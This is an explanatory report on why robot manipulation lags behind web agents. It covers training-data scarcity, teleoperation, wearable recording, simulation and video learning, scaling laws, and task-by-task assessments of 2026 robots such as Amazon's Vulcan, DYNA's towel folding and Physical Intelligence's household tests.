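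Inference Magazine argues that with perfect software, today's robots could do some valuable work, but their hardware would still keep them from doing everything that people do with their hands. A commenter replied that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot in hours, so a sufficiently capable AI should manage at least as well. The commenter, who claims no expertise in robot hardware, also remembers an old video of a teleoperated robot folding sheets and clearing a table.

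These two arguments are about different parts of the gap. The reader is probably right that better software would let robots do much more with the hands they have, including a good deal of ordinary housework. But people do some tasks almost entirely by feel, such as finding a key at the bottom of a full bag. A person steering a hand with 17 touch sensors would struggle to find the key too, and software that only matched her skill would still fail.

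## Why robot training data is scarce, and what simulation and video can add

Software that makes better use of existing robot hands has to learn from examples. The internet has plenty of web pages that a language model can learn from as they are, but almost no recordings that pair a view of a kettle with the motor commands used to lift it. People have to make those recordings, and this is slow, which is one of the main reasons to expect manipulation to arrive later than web agents.

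### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported teleoperated robot dataset held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be ready in 100,000 years.

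Someone reading 300 tokens a minute nonstop would get through about 158 million tokens a year, or about 16 trillion in 100,000 years. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the estimate of 100,000 years of reading is about right.

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens instead of time, and estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a widely used robot dataset, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a language model's training text. The dataset's paper, *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), describes more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot, which 34 laboratories had recorded separately. Karl Pertsch, one of the dataset's organisers, puts the total at about 2,000 hours in an interview with Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is less than three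 months of continuous recording, or about 1/440,000 of Goldberg's 100,000 years. The two ratios differ by only about a factor of two, even though one compares tokens and the other compares time.

But an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion are not equivalent amounts of data. A two-armed robot that receives 14 target positions 50 times a second produces about 22 billion numbers a year, 140 times as many as the reader's tokens, even without the camera images. Most of these numbers add little information because they are almost the same as the ones just before them. Zhong and colleagues describe an encoding that uses this repetition to represent the same motion with up to 13 times fewer tokens. Encoding the same recordings differently could therefore change a ratio of 1/200,000 by a factor of ten.

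Both estimates also compare robot data with a language model's pretraining, which many robots now get too. π0.7, for example, started from a model that could already recognise a kettle. The data such a robot lacks is more like the browsing trajectories that turn a language model into a web agent. Open X-Embodiment has about seven times as many trajectories as FaraGen, the largest of the synthetic browsing sets compared earlier. Web agents learn more from fewer trajectories because pretraining covers online shops much better than it covers how to grip objects.

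Robot data is scarce, but the 100,000-year figure doesn't measure how much more a robot needs. Language models became useful with much less data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Construction Physics. Reading that much text at the same speed would take about 1,900 years.

### If collection speeds up

Goldberg doesn't seriously expect to wait 100,000 years, and most of his essay is about how to shorten the wait. His extrapolation assumes that people collect the same amount every year. If they collect one year of data in the first year, and g times as much in each year as in the year before, the total after n years is

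(gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

The table shows how long it would take to reach his target and the GPT-3-sized one:

| Growth in yearly collection | 1,900 years of data | 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 years | 100,000 years |
| Doubling | 11 years | 17 years |
| Tenfold | 5 years | 6 years |

Once collection is growing, the size of the target matters much less. With annual doubling, a target 50 times smaller saves only six years.

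Collection has grown, but by how much depends on what counts as robot data. Goldberg's essay reports that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, recorded 22 robot-years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. This data covers a narrow kind of work. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies, told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in 2025, or about 11 years.

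The robotics company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of training data in November 2025 (*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*) and more than half a million by April 2026 (*GEN-1*). Larger collections of video from wearable cameras followed. According to a press release from the data company Unidata, Build AI's collection of factory footage reached a million hours in April 2026. In November, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from its own million-hour collection (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

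| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Who or what did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | 2,000 | 0.2 | Robots |
| Ambi, 2025 | About 193,000 | 22 | Package-sorting robots |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Over 100,000 | 11 | Robots, some steered by people |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| Build AI, April 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | Factory workers |
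| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | People, with head and hand tracking |

The amount of data grew much more than tenfold, from one year in August 2025 to 114 years in 2026, but much of the increase comes from recording people instead of robots. Public robot data has grown slowly. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks held 3,500 hours in September 2026, less than twice as much as Open X-Embodiment had three years earlier.

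Generalist AI's growth was also steadier than the totals suggest. In November 2025, it said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week and that the rate was accelerating. It added the next 230,000 hours in about five months, at roughly 10,600 hours a week. That is about 60 years of data every year, but at a constant rate it would still take some 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data.

The startup micro1 collects data faster. Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, which relays a CNN report, describes about 4,000 people in 71 countries who film their chores for the company and send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. It also cites experts who think robots will need billions of hours. One billion hours is about 114,000 years, so their target is at least as large as Goldberg's.

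### Teleoperation

Recordings of a teleoperated robot contain only motions the robot can make, along with what its cameras saw. They are expensive because every hour of data needs a robot and a person to steer it. Construction Physics adds that operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (2023) notes that Google's RT-1 dataset took 17 months to collect.

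Cheaper hardware has helped. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a robotics researcher, credits much of the recent progress to ALOHA, a low-cost robot design for two-handed work. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single laboratory arm cost when the author was in graduate school.

Laboratories can also pool their data. Pertsch told Davison that in 2023 the largest datasets in research use held a few tens of hours, and that the Open X-Embodiment team assembled 2,000 hours within months. Robots could learn to some extent from each other's data. One could pick up a Coke can after training that included other robots' data, though its own data contained no Coke cans. But laboratories can pool their old recordings only once, and these were not very varied. *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* counted 73 datasets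 in the collection, of which 55 covered a single arm and only one covered two-handed tasks. Most of the recorded skills involved picking something up and putting it down, so a robot could learn from them to place a kettle on a counter but would learn little about opening its lid under a tap.

Recording in more varied places is slow. For DROID, which became part of Open X-Embodiment, 50 people on three continents collected data in realistic settings, including graduate students' homes. Pertsch recalled that one colleague spent a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. In surgery, *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) describes 780 hours of data collected jointly by more than 50 institutions, with 489 of those hours coming from one company, CMR Surgical.

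### Wearable devices

A person can record data without a robot by doing the task while wearing sensors. Understanding AI describes gloves and exoskeletons that make the wearer move more like a robot, so the recordings transfer to robots more easily. These devices are cheap enough to send to many homes and workplaces. The wearer can also feel the object and work at normal speed, which Generalist AI considers an advantage over teleoperation.

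The company's results are the best evidence that this works. It pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 on recordings from people, with no robot data at all. For each task in the GEN-1 tests, it then added about an hour of data from the robot. These are the success rates it reported:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
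| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is a fairly clean measure of what pretraining added. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own attempts, so more human data may explain only part of its further gain. All these figures come from the company's own tests of tasks it chose to show, and it says some other tasks didn't reach 99 percent. The robots also had an hour of practice on each task, which a robot filling a kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't get. Even so, the results undermine the assumption that most robot training data has to come from robots.

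The hour of robot data matters because, as O'Shei points out, a recording of a person lacks the turning forces at the robot's joints, readings from its touch sensors and the limits of its motors. Head and hand tracking help developers convert the person's movements into a path a robot arm can follow, but they don't show how firmly the person held the object.

### Simulation for walking and for grasping

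A simulated robot can practise without hardware, and thousands of copies can run at once. The humanoid company Figure taught its robot to walk this way and said the robot gained years of experience in a few hours, according to Understanding AI. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation. The model could then keep a four-legged robot moving after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

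This works better for walking than for handling objects because a robot that is walking or doing a backflip deals mainly with its own body, and its makers can weigh each part and measure each motor. The ground may be rough or slippery, but only the feet touch it, and the robot can often correct one bad step with the next. A gripper has to handle objects that its makers have never measured. Goldberg explains that simulators can't yet model friction and small deformations accurately enough to get the details of a grip right, even when the result looks convincing. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

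Rewards are also harder to set up for robots. A robot that moves at random will almost never pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot failed to learn hammering when the reward came only at the end. After researchers added rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer, it learned in 50 hours but hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. Web agents also usually start with some imitation, but their first examples can come from another model instead of a person.

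One way to cope with an inaccurate simulator is to vary it, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Let ξ stand for settings such as the friction, the weight of the object and the lag of the motors. Training then raises

E over ξ ~ P of [ average of R(τ) in a simulator with settings ξ ]

where P is the range of settings the developers choose. A model that succeeds across the whole range has a good chance of succeeding in the real world, provided that the real settings lie inside it or close to it. The real friction may be unknown, but it only has to resemble something the model has practised with.

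OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube, after concluding that it couldn't model the physics accurately enough. The training system kept widening the range of simulation settings, so the model had to handle increasingly strange versions of the cube. Construction Physics puts the total at 13,000 years of simulated experience. The project showed that a real hand could learn a very delicate skill from simulation, but teaching one hand to turn one object took more than a tenth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. A year of simulated practice is therefore worth much less than a year of varied human experience.

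A recent project at the Allen Institute for AI used much less simulated time but far more scenes. According to Understanding AI, the team used programs to generate 5,704 hours of robot trajectories in 94,200 simulated environments, varying details such as the cameras. The trained model could then control a real robot to put an apple on a plate and do several similar tasks, which shows that simulation can teach at least some manipulation. The dataset is larger than any open collection from physical robots, and programs generated its demonstrations, much as in synthetic browsing pipelines.

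The successful tasks involved rigid objects, and the team had chosen tasks that current simulators handle well. The team lists tight insertions, cloth, food and liquids as unsolved. In the kettle task, a robot might therefore learn in simulation to find the handle and lift the lid, because the simulator can model rigid and hinged parts, but learning from simulated water would be much harder.

Simulation can also show a robot what to do without teaching it the physics. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can learn a task from a single demonstration. IoT Tech News reports that a demonstration recorded entirely in a simulator was enough to get a real robot to do the equivalent task, even though the model was pretrained without simulated data. The model had presumably learned about friction and contact from its real data, so the simulated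 example only had to show the goal and the order of the steps. This is a company demonstration, but it suggests a use for simulators that are too inaccurate for robots to practice in.

### Learning from video

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Even if a robot could learn from every minute, that would be only about a third of the way to 100,000 years. Most of the videos don't show anyone handling objects, though many show people cooking or folding laundry.

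To turn such a clip into training data, a program has to estimate the hand's three-dimensional position in each frame, convert it into a position for the gripper, and work out how the robot's joints could reach it. The estimate is harder to make if the camera moves or the kettle hides the fingers. Goldberg says that computer vision can track hands and objects approximately, but he doesn't expect it to recover precise finger motions in the foreseeable future. Video also doesn't measure force directly, and a hand squeezing a glass looks almost the same as one resting on it.

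A model can still learn a lot from video about how tasks unfold. *RynnVLA-001* (2025) selected 12 million first-person clips of people handling things and trained a model to predict the next frames from a single image and an instruction. Given a picture of a kettle and the instruction to open it, such a model might predict a hand moving to the lid. This training didn't teach the model which commands a robot needed, so *RynnVLA-001* added further training to connect the predicted frames to those commands.

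Another project, EgoScale, got useful gains from pretraining on human video. But EgoScale also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by more training on robot data, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Both results fit Pertsch's view that human data alone is "not a silver bullet". He expects robots to need a large amount of their own data for fine control.

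Companies can get better video by recording it themselves. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras mounted under the brims of its cleaners' caps, so it could sell the footage to robotics companies. First-person video is closer to what a robot's cameras see, and a company can add equipment to record information that ordinary video lacks. Unidata, for example, sells a system that records depth and the position of the camera and body. Unidata has a commercial interest in pointing out the faults of plain video, but it also admits that its own recordings don't yet include touch.

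Footage costs more to prepare for training than to film. An unnamed industry expert cited by EconoTimes estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 to 800 million yuan, which a large company could pay, but a billion hours would cost 600 to 800 billion. Buyers also want footage that suits their own robots, which makes it harder for a supplier to spread the cost over several customers.

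### Simulators learned from video

A video model can serve as a simulator if it predicts what the cameras will show after each robot command, much as the learned web simulators generate the next page after a click. Nobody has to write equations for running water or wrinkled cloth, because both appear in its training videos.

Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's Cosmos video models supplied some of the training data for GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots. NVIDIA describes GR00T N1's training data as a pyramid, with web data and human videos at the large base, synthetic data in the middle and real robot data at the small top. This mixture makes it difficult to tell how much the generated video helped.

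Video models can share a weakness of web simulators, which tended to predict that an agent's actions would succeed. A video model could show a robot hand lifting a kettle when the real fingers would have slipped. This mistake would be hard to detect because the video might look perfectly realistic. The Allen Institute researchers think generated worlds may eventually extend their method to cloth and tight insertions, but they have not yet tested this.

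### Data from robots at work

Goldberg's preferred solution is to put robots to work now and save the data they record. If the robots do useful work, customers pay for the data collection, and better data lets the robots take on more jobs. Roboticists call this a data flywheel. At that scale, 10,000 robots running around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years.

The difficulty is getting the first robots to work well enough to sell. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Understanding AI that this is a chicken-and-egg problem, because useful robots need data and the data is supposed to come from useful robots. Goldberg would get around it by combining machine learning with conventional engineering, in which people write programs for parts of the job such as planning the arm's path. Ambi's package sorters use this approach, and human operators help when a machine drops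 a package, which happens a few times an hour. The company has since used its sorting data to help train its machines to stack packages.

A working robot also tends to repeat the same task. Construction Physics describes Physical Intelligence's early attempt at a data flywheel in a chocolate factory, and warns that a robot doing one job under nearly constant conditions produces data of limited use. Ten thousand package-sorting robots could reach Goldberg's total without collecting any data on how to turn on a tap.

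*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one cycle in which a robot collected data while working and the data then improved its model. For two weeks, the robot moved along the aisles of a university library and photographed 2,103 shelves of mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean books. A vision-language model read the titles, and a program checked its answers against the library's catalogue. Training on the images that passed this check raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32.0 to 71.8 percent, and the robot saved librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of work.

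This is a convincing demonstration of the idea, but the improvement was in reading. The arm only positioned a camera and never picked up a book. The catalogue also let the researchers check results with almost no extra effort, and a robot filling kettles would have nothing comparable. The project fits the expectation that web agents will arrive before robotic manipulation fairly well, since even a robot's data seems easiest to use when the task is looking and reading.

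### Does more data keep helping?

In language models, prediction errors fall in a regular way as the training data grows, which lets developers estimate what more data will buy. Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. Generalist AI reports one for robots in its GEN-0 post. If D is the number of recorded trajectories in pretraining, the model's error on a task after further training is about

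L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D_c and α are constants that the company fits to its results. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as much data. Purely as an illustration, if α were 0.2, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Starting from GEN-0's 270,000 hours and adding 10,000 a week, that would take about 16 years. A scaling law therefore makes progress predictable without necessarily making it quick.

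To test the relationship, the company pretrained models on different amounts of data and then trained each on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced prediction error on all 16. It also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons, which is stronger evidence because a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete a task. The model also had to be large enough to keep benefiting from more data. One with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve.

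The same post's claim that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" goes too far, because the company was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week and expected its models to improve as a result. The post also says that data quality and variety matter more than volume. This is plausible, but in the published comparison of eight pretraining sets, the errors on dexterous tasks differ by less than 5 percent. Other groups can't check either claim without access to the data, most of which is private.

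Epoch AI found that, in data up to mid-2025, the largest manipulation models typically used about 1 percent as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields. This figure comes from comparing two trend lines and includes the compute used to train any language or image model the robot model was built on. Robot-specific training used much less. Epoch AI's largest estimate for it is about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, or about 1/5,000 of the 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released the same summer.

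The estimates are rough, and Epoch AI left out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute well enough. It attributes the gap largely to scarce data, based on conversations with experts and their public comments rather than the estimates, and says that hardware may also play a part. The explanation is reasonable, because several companies that build robot models have far more computing power than they use on those models.

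If data is what holds manipulation back, robots might not arrive much later than web agents. A large new supply of data could bring rapid progress, because the computers to train on it already exist. The second premise, that developers can generate browsing data cheaply while robot data is scarce, still holds for recordings of robots. It is weaker for recordings of people, because companies now collect millions of hours of them. How long the shortage lasts depends on how much robot data those recordings can replace in training.

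### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025, six roboticists debated this question at a conference in Atlanta, with Goldberg as moderator. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments in the journal Science Robotics, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics equations work well in controlled settings but not outside them, and that nobody can write a complete model of folding laundry. Her laboratory records volunteers cooking in a kitchen, including their gaze and the pressure of their fingertips. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways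 that engineers previously had to program.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried that a system trained only on examples may work and then suddenly fail without anyone being able to explain why, which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard argued that the success of data in language may not carry over to robotics, because physical tasks vary endlessly and real data is scarce. Park argued that a robot shouldn't have to rediscover the laws of motion and force from recordings, and that these laws can also help researchers decide which data to collect.

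Some of this disagreement is about what "solve" means. A robot that fills a kettle correctly 99 times out of 100 would satisfy many people on the data side, but Kaelbling would want to know what it does with the boiling water when it fails. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for combining the two approaches. He gave examples of robots that learned only from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could have predicted. Tedrake also expects robots to need both, and thinks solving robotics may take decades.

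*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* was written by someone who used to favour separate, engineered components and now expects learning from data to win out over them eventually. He also thinks that human demonstrations will run out, and that robots will have to improve through their own practice. Goldberg agrees that data will eventually win, but doubts that the public or investors will wait for enough of it to accumulate by teleoperation. He argues for conventional engineering largely because it would get robots into paid work sooner, where they could start collecting the data themselves.

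## What robots can manipulate in 2026

By 2026, several companies were using robots to handle goods every day, mostly in warehouses, but nobody had shown a robot that could clean a whole kitchen after a meal. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots task by task for Epoch AI in February. They relied on published results, company videos and interviews with roboticists rather than their own tests, so many of their figures come from company claims.

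### Eight tasks on a five-level scale

The assessment covers only robots that act without human control. That excludes most industrial robots, which repeat a programmed motion or follow an operator. For each task, Rivière and Denain looked at the best robot of any shape, and they chose tasks that have economic value, use skills that matter elsewhere, and have enough evidence to judge. They gave each task one of five levels:

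1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the skills in controlled surroundings, with reasonable reliability.
4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or within a narrow range of work.
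5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, at the safety and quality the field requires, and have proven their economic value.

The top level corresponds roughly to routine paid use. These were the verdicts in February, with speeds compared to a person's:

| Task | Level | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99%, according to interviews | Close to human | Many kinds of item, at a fixed station |
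| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% in an hour-long video | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items | Mostly 5 to 10 times slower | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails on the first try | Slow, in videos sped up to 10 times | New homes and items |
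| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does the whole job | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some new homes, for parts of the job |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 100% on four rigid connectors, outside a PC case | 27 seconds per connector | Not tried inside a case |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Positions planks while a person does the screwing | Not given | Not shown |
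| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | Sandwich 2.5 times slower | Not shown |

The levels depend a good deal on how the task is defined. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99 percent reliability. Rivière and Denain mention this claim but rate cable insertion much lower, because their task takes place inside a cramped PC case. Their cooking task requires a robot to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot has attempted.

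They also rated watering houseplants, which is closer to filling a kettle than anything in the table, and found significant limits. A Unitree G1 humanoid watered plants at least half as fast as a human but poured some of the water on the leaves and the floor. No company had shown a robot doing the task with new plants or in a new place. Filling a kettle also involves a lid and a tap.

### Vulcan, at a station built for one job

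Amazon keeps much of its stock in tall fabric shelving units called pods, which mobile robots carry around the warehouse. Each pod has many small compartments, with elastic bands across the front to stop items falling out. Amazon's two Vulcan robot systems work on these pods. One puts items in, which Amazon calls stowing, and the other takes them out.

Amazon didn't design the pods for robots, and the bands make them harder to see into and reach into. It designed nearly everything else at the station around the job. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe the process:

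1. A person checks each item, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person supplies three robots.
2. The conveyor carries each item to a rack with 32 slots beside a robot.
3. Cameras photograph the pod, and a program estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment.
4. Another program chooses an item, a compartment and a way of inserting the item.
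5. A foam disc turns the item to the right angle, while a separate machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way.
6. The robot slides a thin metal plank into the compartment to push the contents aside. Small conveyor belts on its two fingers then feed the item in.

With up to 32 items and 52 compartments, the program can have 1,664 pairs to choose from, so the robot can usually avoid the hard ones. A newer version of the program estimates the chance p that each option will work and favours the one with the highest expected rate,

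p · (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) · N / (T + t₀)

where N is the number of items stowed so far, T is the time spent, and t₁ and t₀ are the times that a success and a failure would take. It raised the stowing rate by about 7 percent over simpler rules.

In Amazon's record of 100,000 stowing attempts, choosing easy jobs made the robot faster and more reliable. In about 80 percent of attempts, the robot tried to put an item into free space, and it succeeded in 91 percent of those. When it had to push other things aside first, it succeeded only 67 percent of the time. Including the time lost on failures, each successful stow took about 12 seconds in free space and 23 seconds with pushing.

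The robot succeeded in 85.9 percent of all attempts. In another 9.3 percent, it couldn't insert the item but kept hold of it, so the item could go back to the rack. The remaining 4.8 percent caused problems, mostly because something fell on the floor. The robot damaged goods in 0.24 percent of attempts. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year, and at that scale the same rate would mean damage in about 34 million stows.

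In March 2025, Vulcan robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. Barchart reports that Vulcan can run 20 hours a day. At the March rate, a robot would stow 4,480 items in that time, compared with 1,944 for a person in an eight-hour shift. Hudson and colleagues also estimate that people would work 4.5 percent faster if robots filled only the top rows, because people need a stepladder to reach those.

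The picking robot did less well in its early months. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports Amazon's results for January to March 2025, when the robot received 6,561 requests that software had already classified as suitable. It tried to remove the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9 percent of the attempts but only 71.5 percent of the requests. In most of the other cases the system stopped before touching anything, for example because it couldn't find a safe place to attach its suction cup. A mobile robot then had to carry the whole pod to a person, which added to the traffic in the warehouse.

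Neither set of results supports a reliability of over 99 percent. Rivière and Denain got that figure from roboticists describing warehouse deployments in general, so it may apply to other robots or count only failures serious enough to stop the work. Amazon's figures are also self-reported, but they are more convincing than most company claims because people checked the outcome of every stow and the paper describes the failures in detail.

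Vulcan also isn't widely used. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) places it in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg, where it has worked since 2025, and says that Amazon plans to expand its use only in 2027. In May 2025, Hogg (2025) had reported further rollouts for 2026. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a robot that coordinated several arms, but had stopped using it in operations by February 2026, according to an update to the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

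On Epoch AI's scale, Vulcan looks more like a pilot than a production deployment. There is a stronger case for counting simpler warehouse robots as production deployments. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Amazon's Robin uses suction cups to lift parcels from a moving pile. By 2023 it had handled more than two billion parcels, according to Huxiu, and a model trained on its past attempts had raised its success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent.

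Robin also makes the verdict on parcel sorting look a little harsh. Rivière and Denain based it on a humanoid made by Figure that had to turn parcels over and flatten plastic packaging so that a scanner could read the labels. Robin's job is easier, since it mainly picks up one parcel at a time and puts it on a mobile robot, but that is a large part of parcel handling.

### DYNA and 200,000 towels

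Laundry is among the household tasks at which robots are most advanced, which is slightly surprising because cloth is so hard for them to handle. The best evidence comes from a 24-hour test by DYNA Robotics, in which its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins without human help, at about 60 percent of human speed and with a 99.4 percent success rate.

In a commercial laundry, a DYNA robot folded over 200,000 towels for 10 clients in three months, and 99 percent of the towels passed the quality check. According to Aigazine, the robot did all of this at Monster Laundry in Sacramento, so the 10 clients were customers of a single business, and the result doesn't show that the robot can move between ten workplaces.

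These are DYNA's figures, and the napkin test and the laundry job must differ in some important way. At 850 a day, folding 200,000 napkins would take almost eight months. To fold 200,000 towels in three months, one robot would have had to fold about 90 an hour around the clock, more than twice the napkin rate. Towels may be quicker to fold, or DYNA may have improved the robot between the test and the job.

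Even so, three months of work for customers is much better evidence than a video. A 1 percent rejection rate means about 22 bad towels a day, which staff can refold. The job also repeats the same few motions on flat, uniform items. DYNA has shown its robots folding shirts at about 40 an hour and working in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. The robots have handled garments that were new to them, though apparently not new types of garment.

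Another laundry robot began work at Sea Breeze Cleaners in early 2026. Weave Robotics ran it with Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model, and it worked autonomously 92 percent of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If people handled the remaining 8 percent, they spent nearly five minutes of every hour on it. That still saves a lot of labor in a laundry with staff nearby, but in a home the owner or a remote operator would have to be available.

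The same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, in a partnership with another robotics company, Ultra Robotics. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner whose robots pack orders for customers as welcoming "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people were still intervening there too.

### Greasy pans, keys and unfamiliar bedrooms

Physical Intelligence has tried a much wider range of household tasks, taken from Benjie Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, which IEEE Spectrum published. The challenge has five events, each with bronze, silver and gold tasks. The gold task for doors is to go through a self-closing door while holding it open. Because Holson chose the tasks, the company couldn't pick only the ones that suited its robot.

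Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold-level results in three of five events and silver in the other two. The robots earned gold by going through a door, unlocking a lock with a key and washing a greasy pan. They were physically unable to do the other two gold tasks because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

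On average, the robots succeeded at the tasks 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. When it trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same data, without π0.6's earlier robot training, that model completed none of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way through on average. This is strong evidence that earlier training on other tasks helps a robot learn a new one.

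In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company's robots have none. The company taught them with hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations.

However, the results provide little evidence about whether the robot's skills transfer to unfamiliar objects. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, and concluded that it had probably trained on those particular locks. To be useful in people's homes, a robot would need to open locks it had not trained on.

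The company's evidence for transfer comes mainly from easier tasks. It trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes and then tested it in new ones. The model put away loose items, collected dirty clothes and made beds almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. π0.6 later folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

Filling a kettle in a strange kitchen requires careful handling in a place the robot doesn't know. In the Olympic results, robots handled objects fairly carefully after practising the task. In the bedroom results, they worked in unfamiliar rooms, but on tasks that needed less precision. A robot that scored 52 percent on a practised task could easily do worse with a new kettle.

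### Tests from outside the robot companies

Independent evidence is less encouraging. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots still fail about 88 percent of household tasks. This is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 52 percent, because a score depends on the tasks and on how much a robot has practised them. In the same index (Stanford HAI, 2026), AI agents fail about one attempt in three. The agents faced different tasks, so the two numbers can't measure the gap between the fields, but both are consistent with web agents arriving first.

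Other tests used general-purpose language models as robot controllers. Anthropic found that these models handled objects far better when they supervised a smaller vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot directly. The smaller model performed worse under supervision than on its own, except on tasks it couldn't do alone, where the strongest supervisors helped. It lost most of its effectiveness when earlier language models supervised it, but kept most of it with the best current ones.

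In the GPT-6 Astra tests, by contrast, Astra's corrections raised π0.5's success rate from 7 to 26 percent. π0.5 was failing nearly all of those tasks on its own, so Astra could fix many failures while risking few successes. An overseer helps most when a robot is struggling with its tasks, as robots usually do in a new home.

Independent testing is rare partly because it is expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to provide the robots and reset the objects after every attempt. RoboArena, a public comparison of robot models, spreads this work among volunteers, who each judge pairs of models. Some volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which the essay treats as a way of gaming the ranking. A team could, for example, finish only the comparisons its own model was winning.

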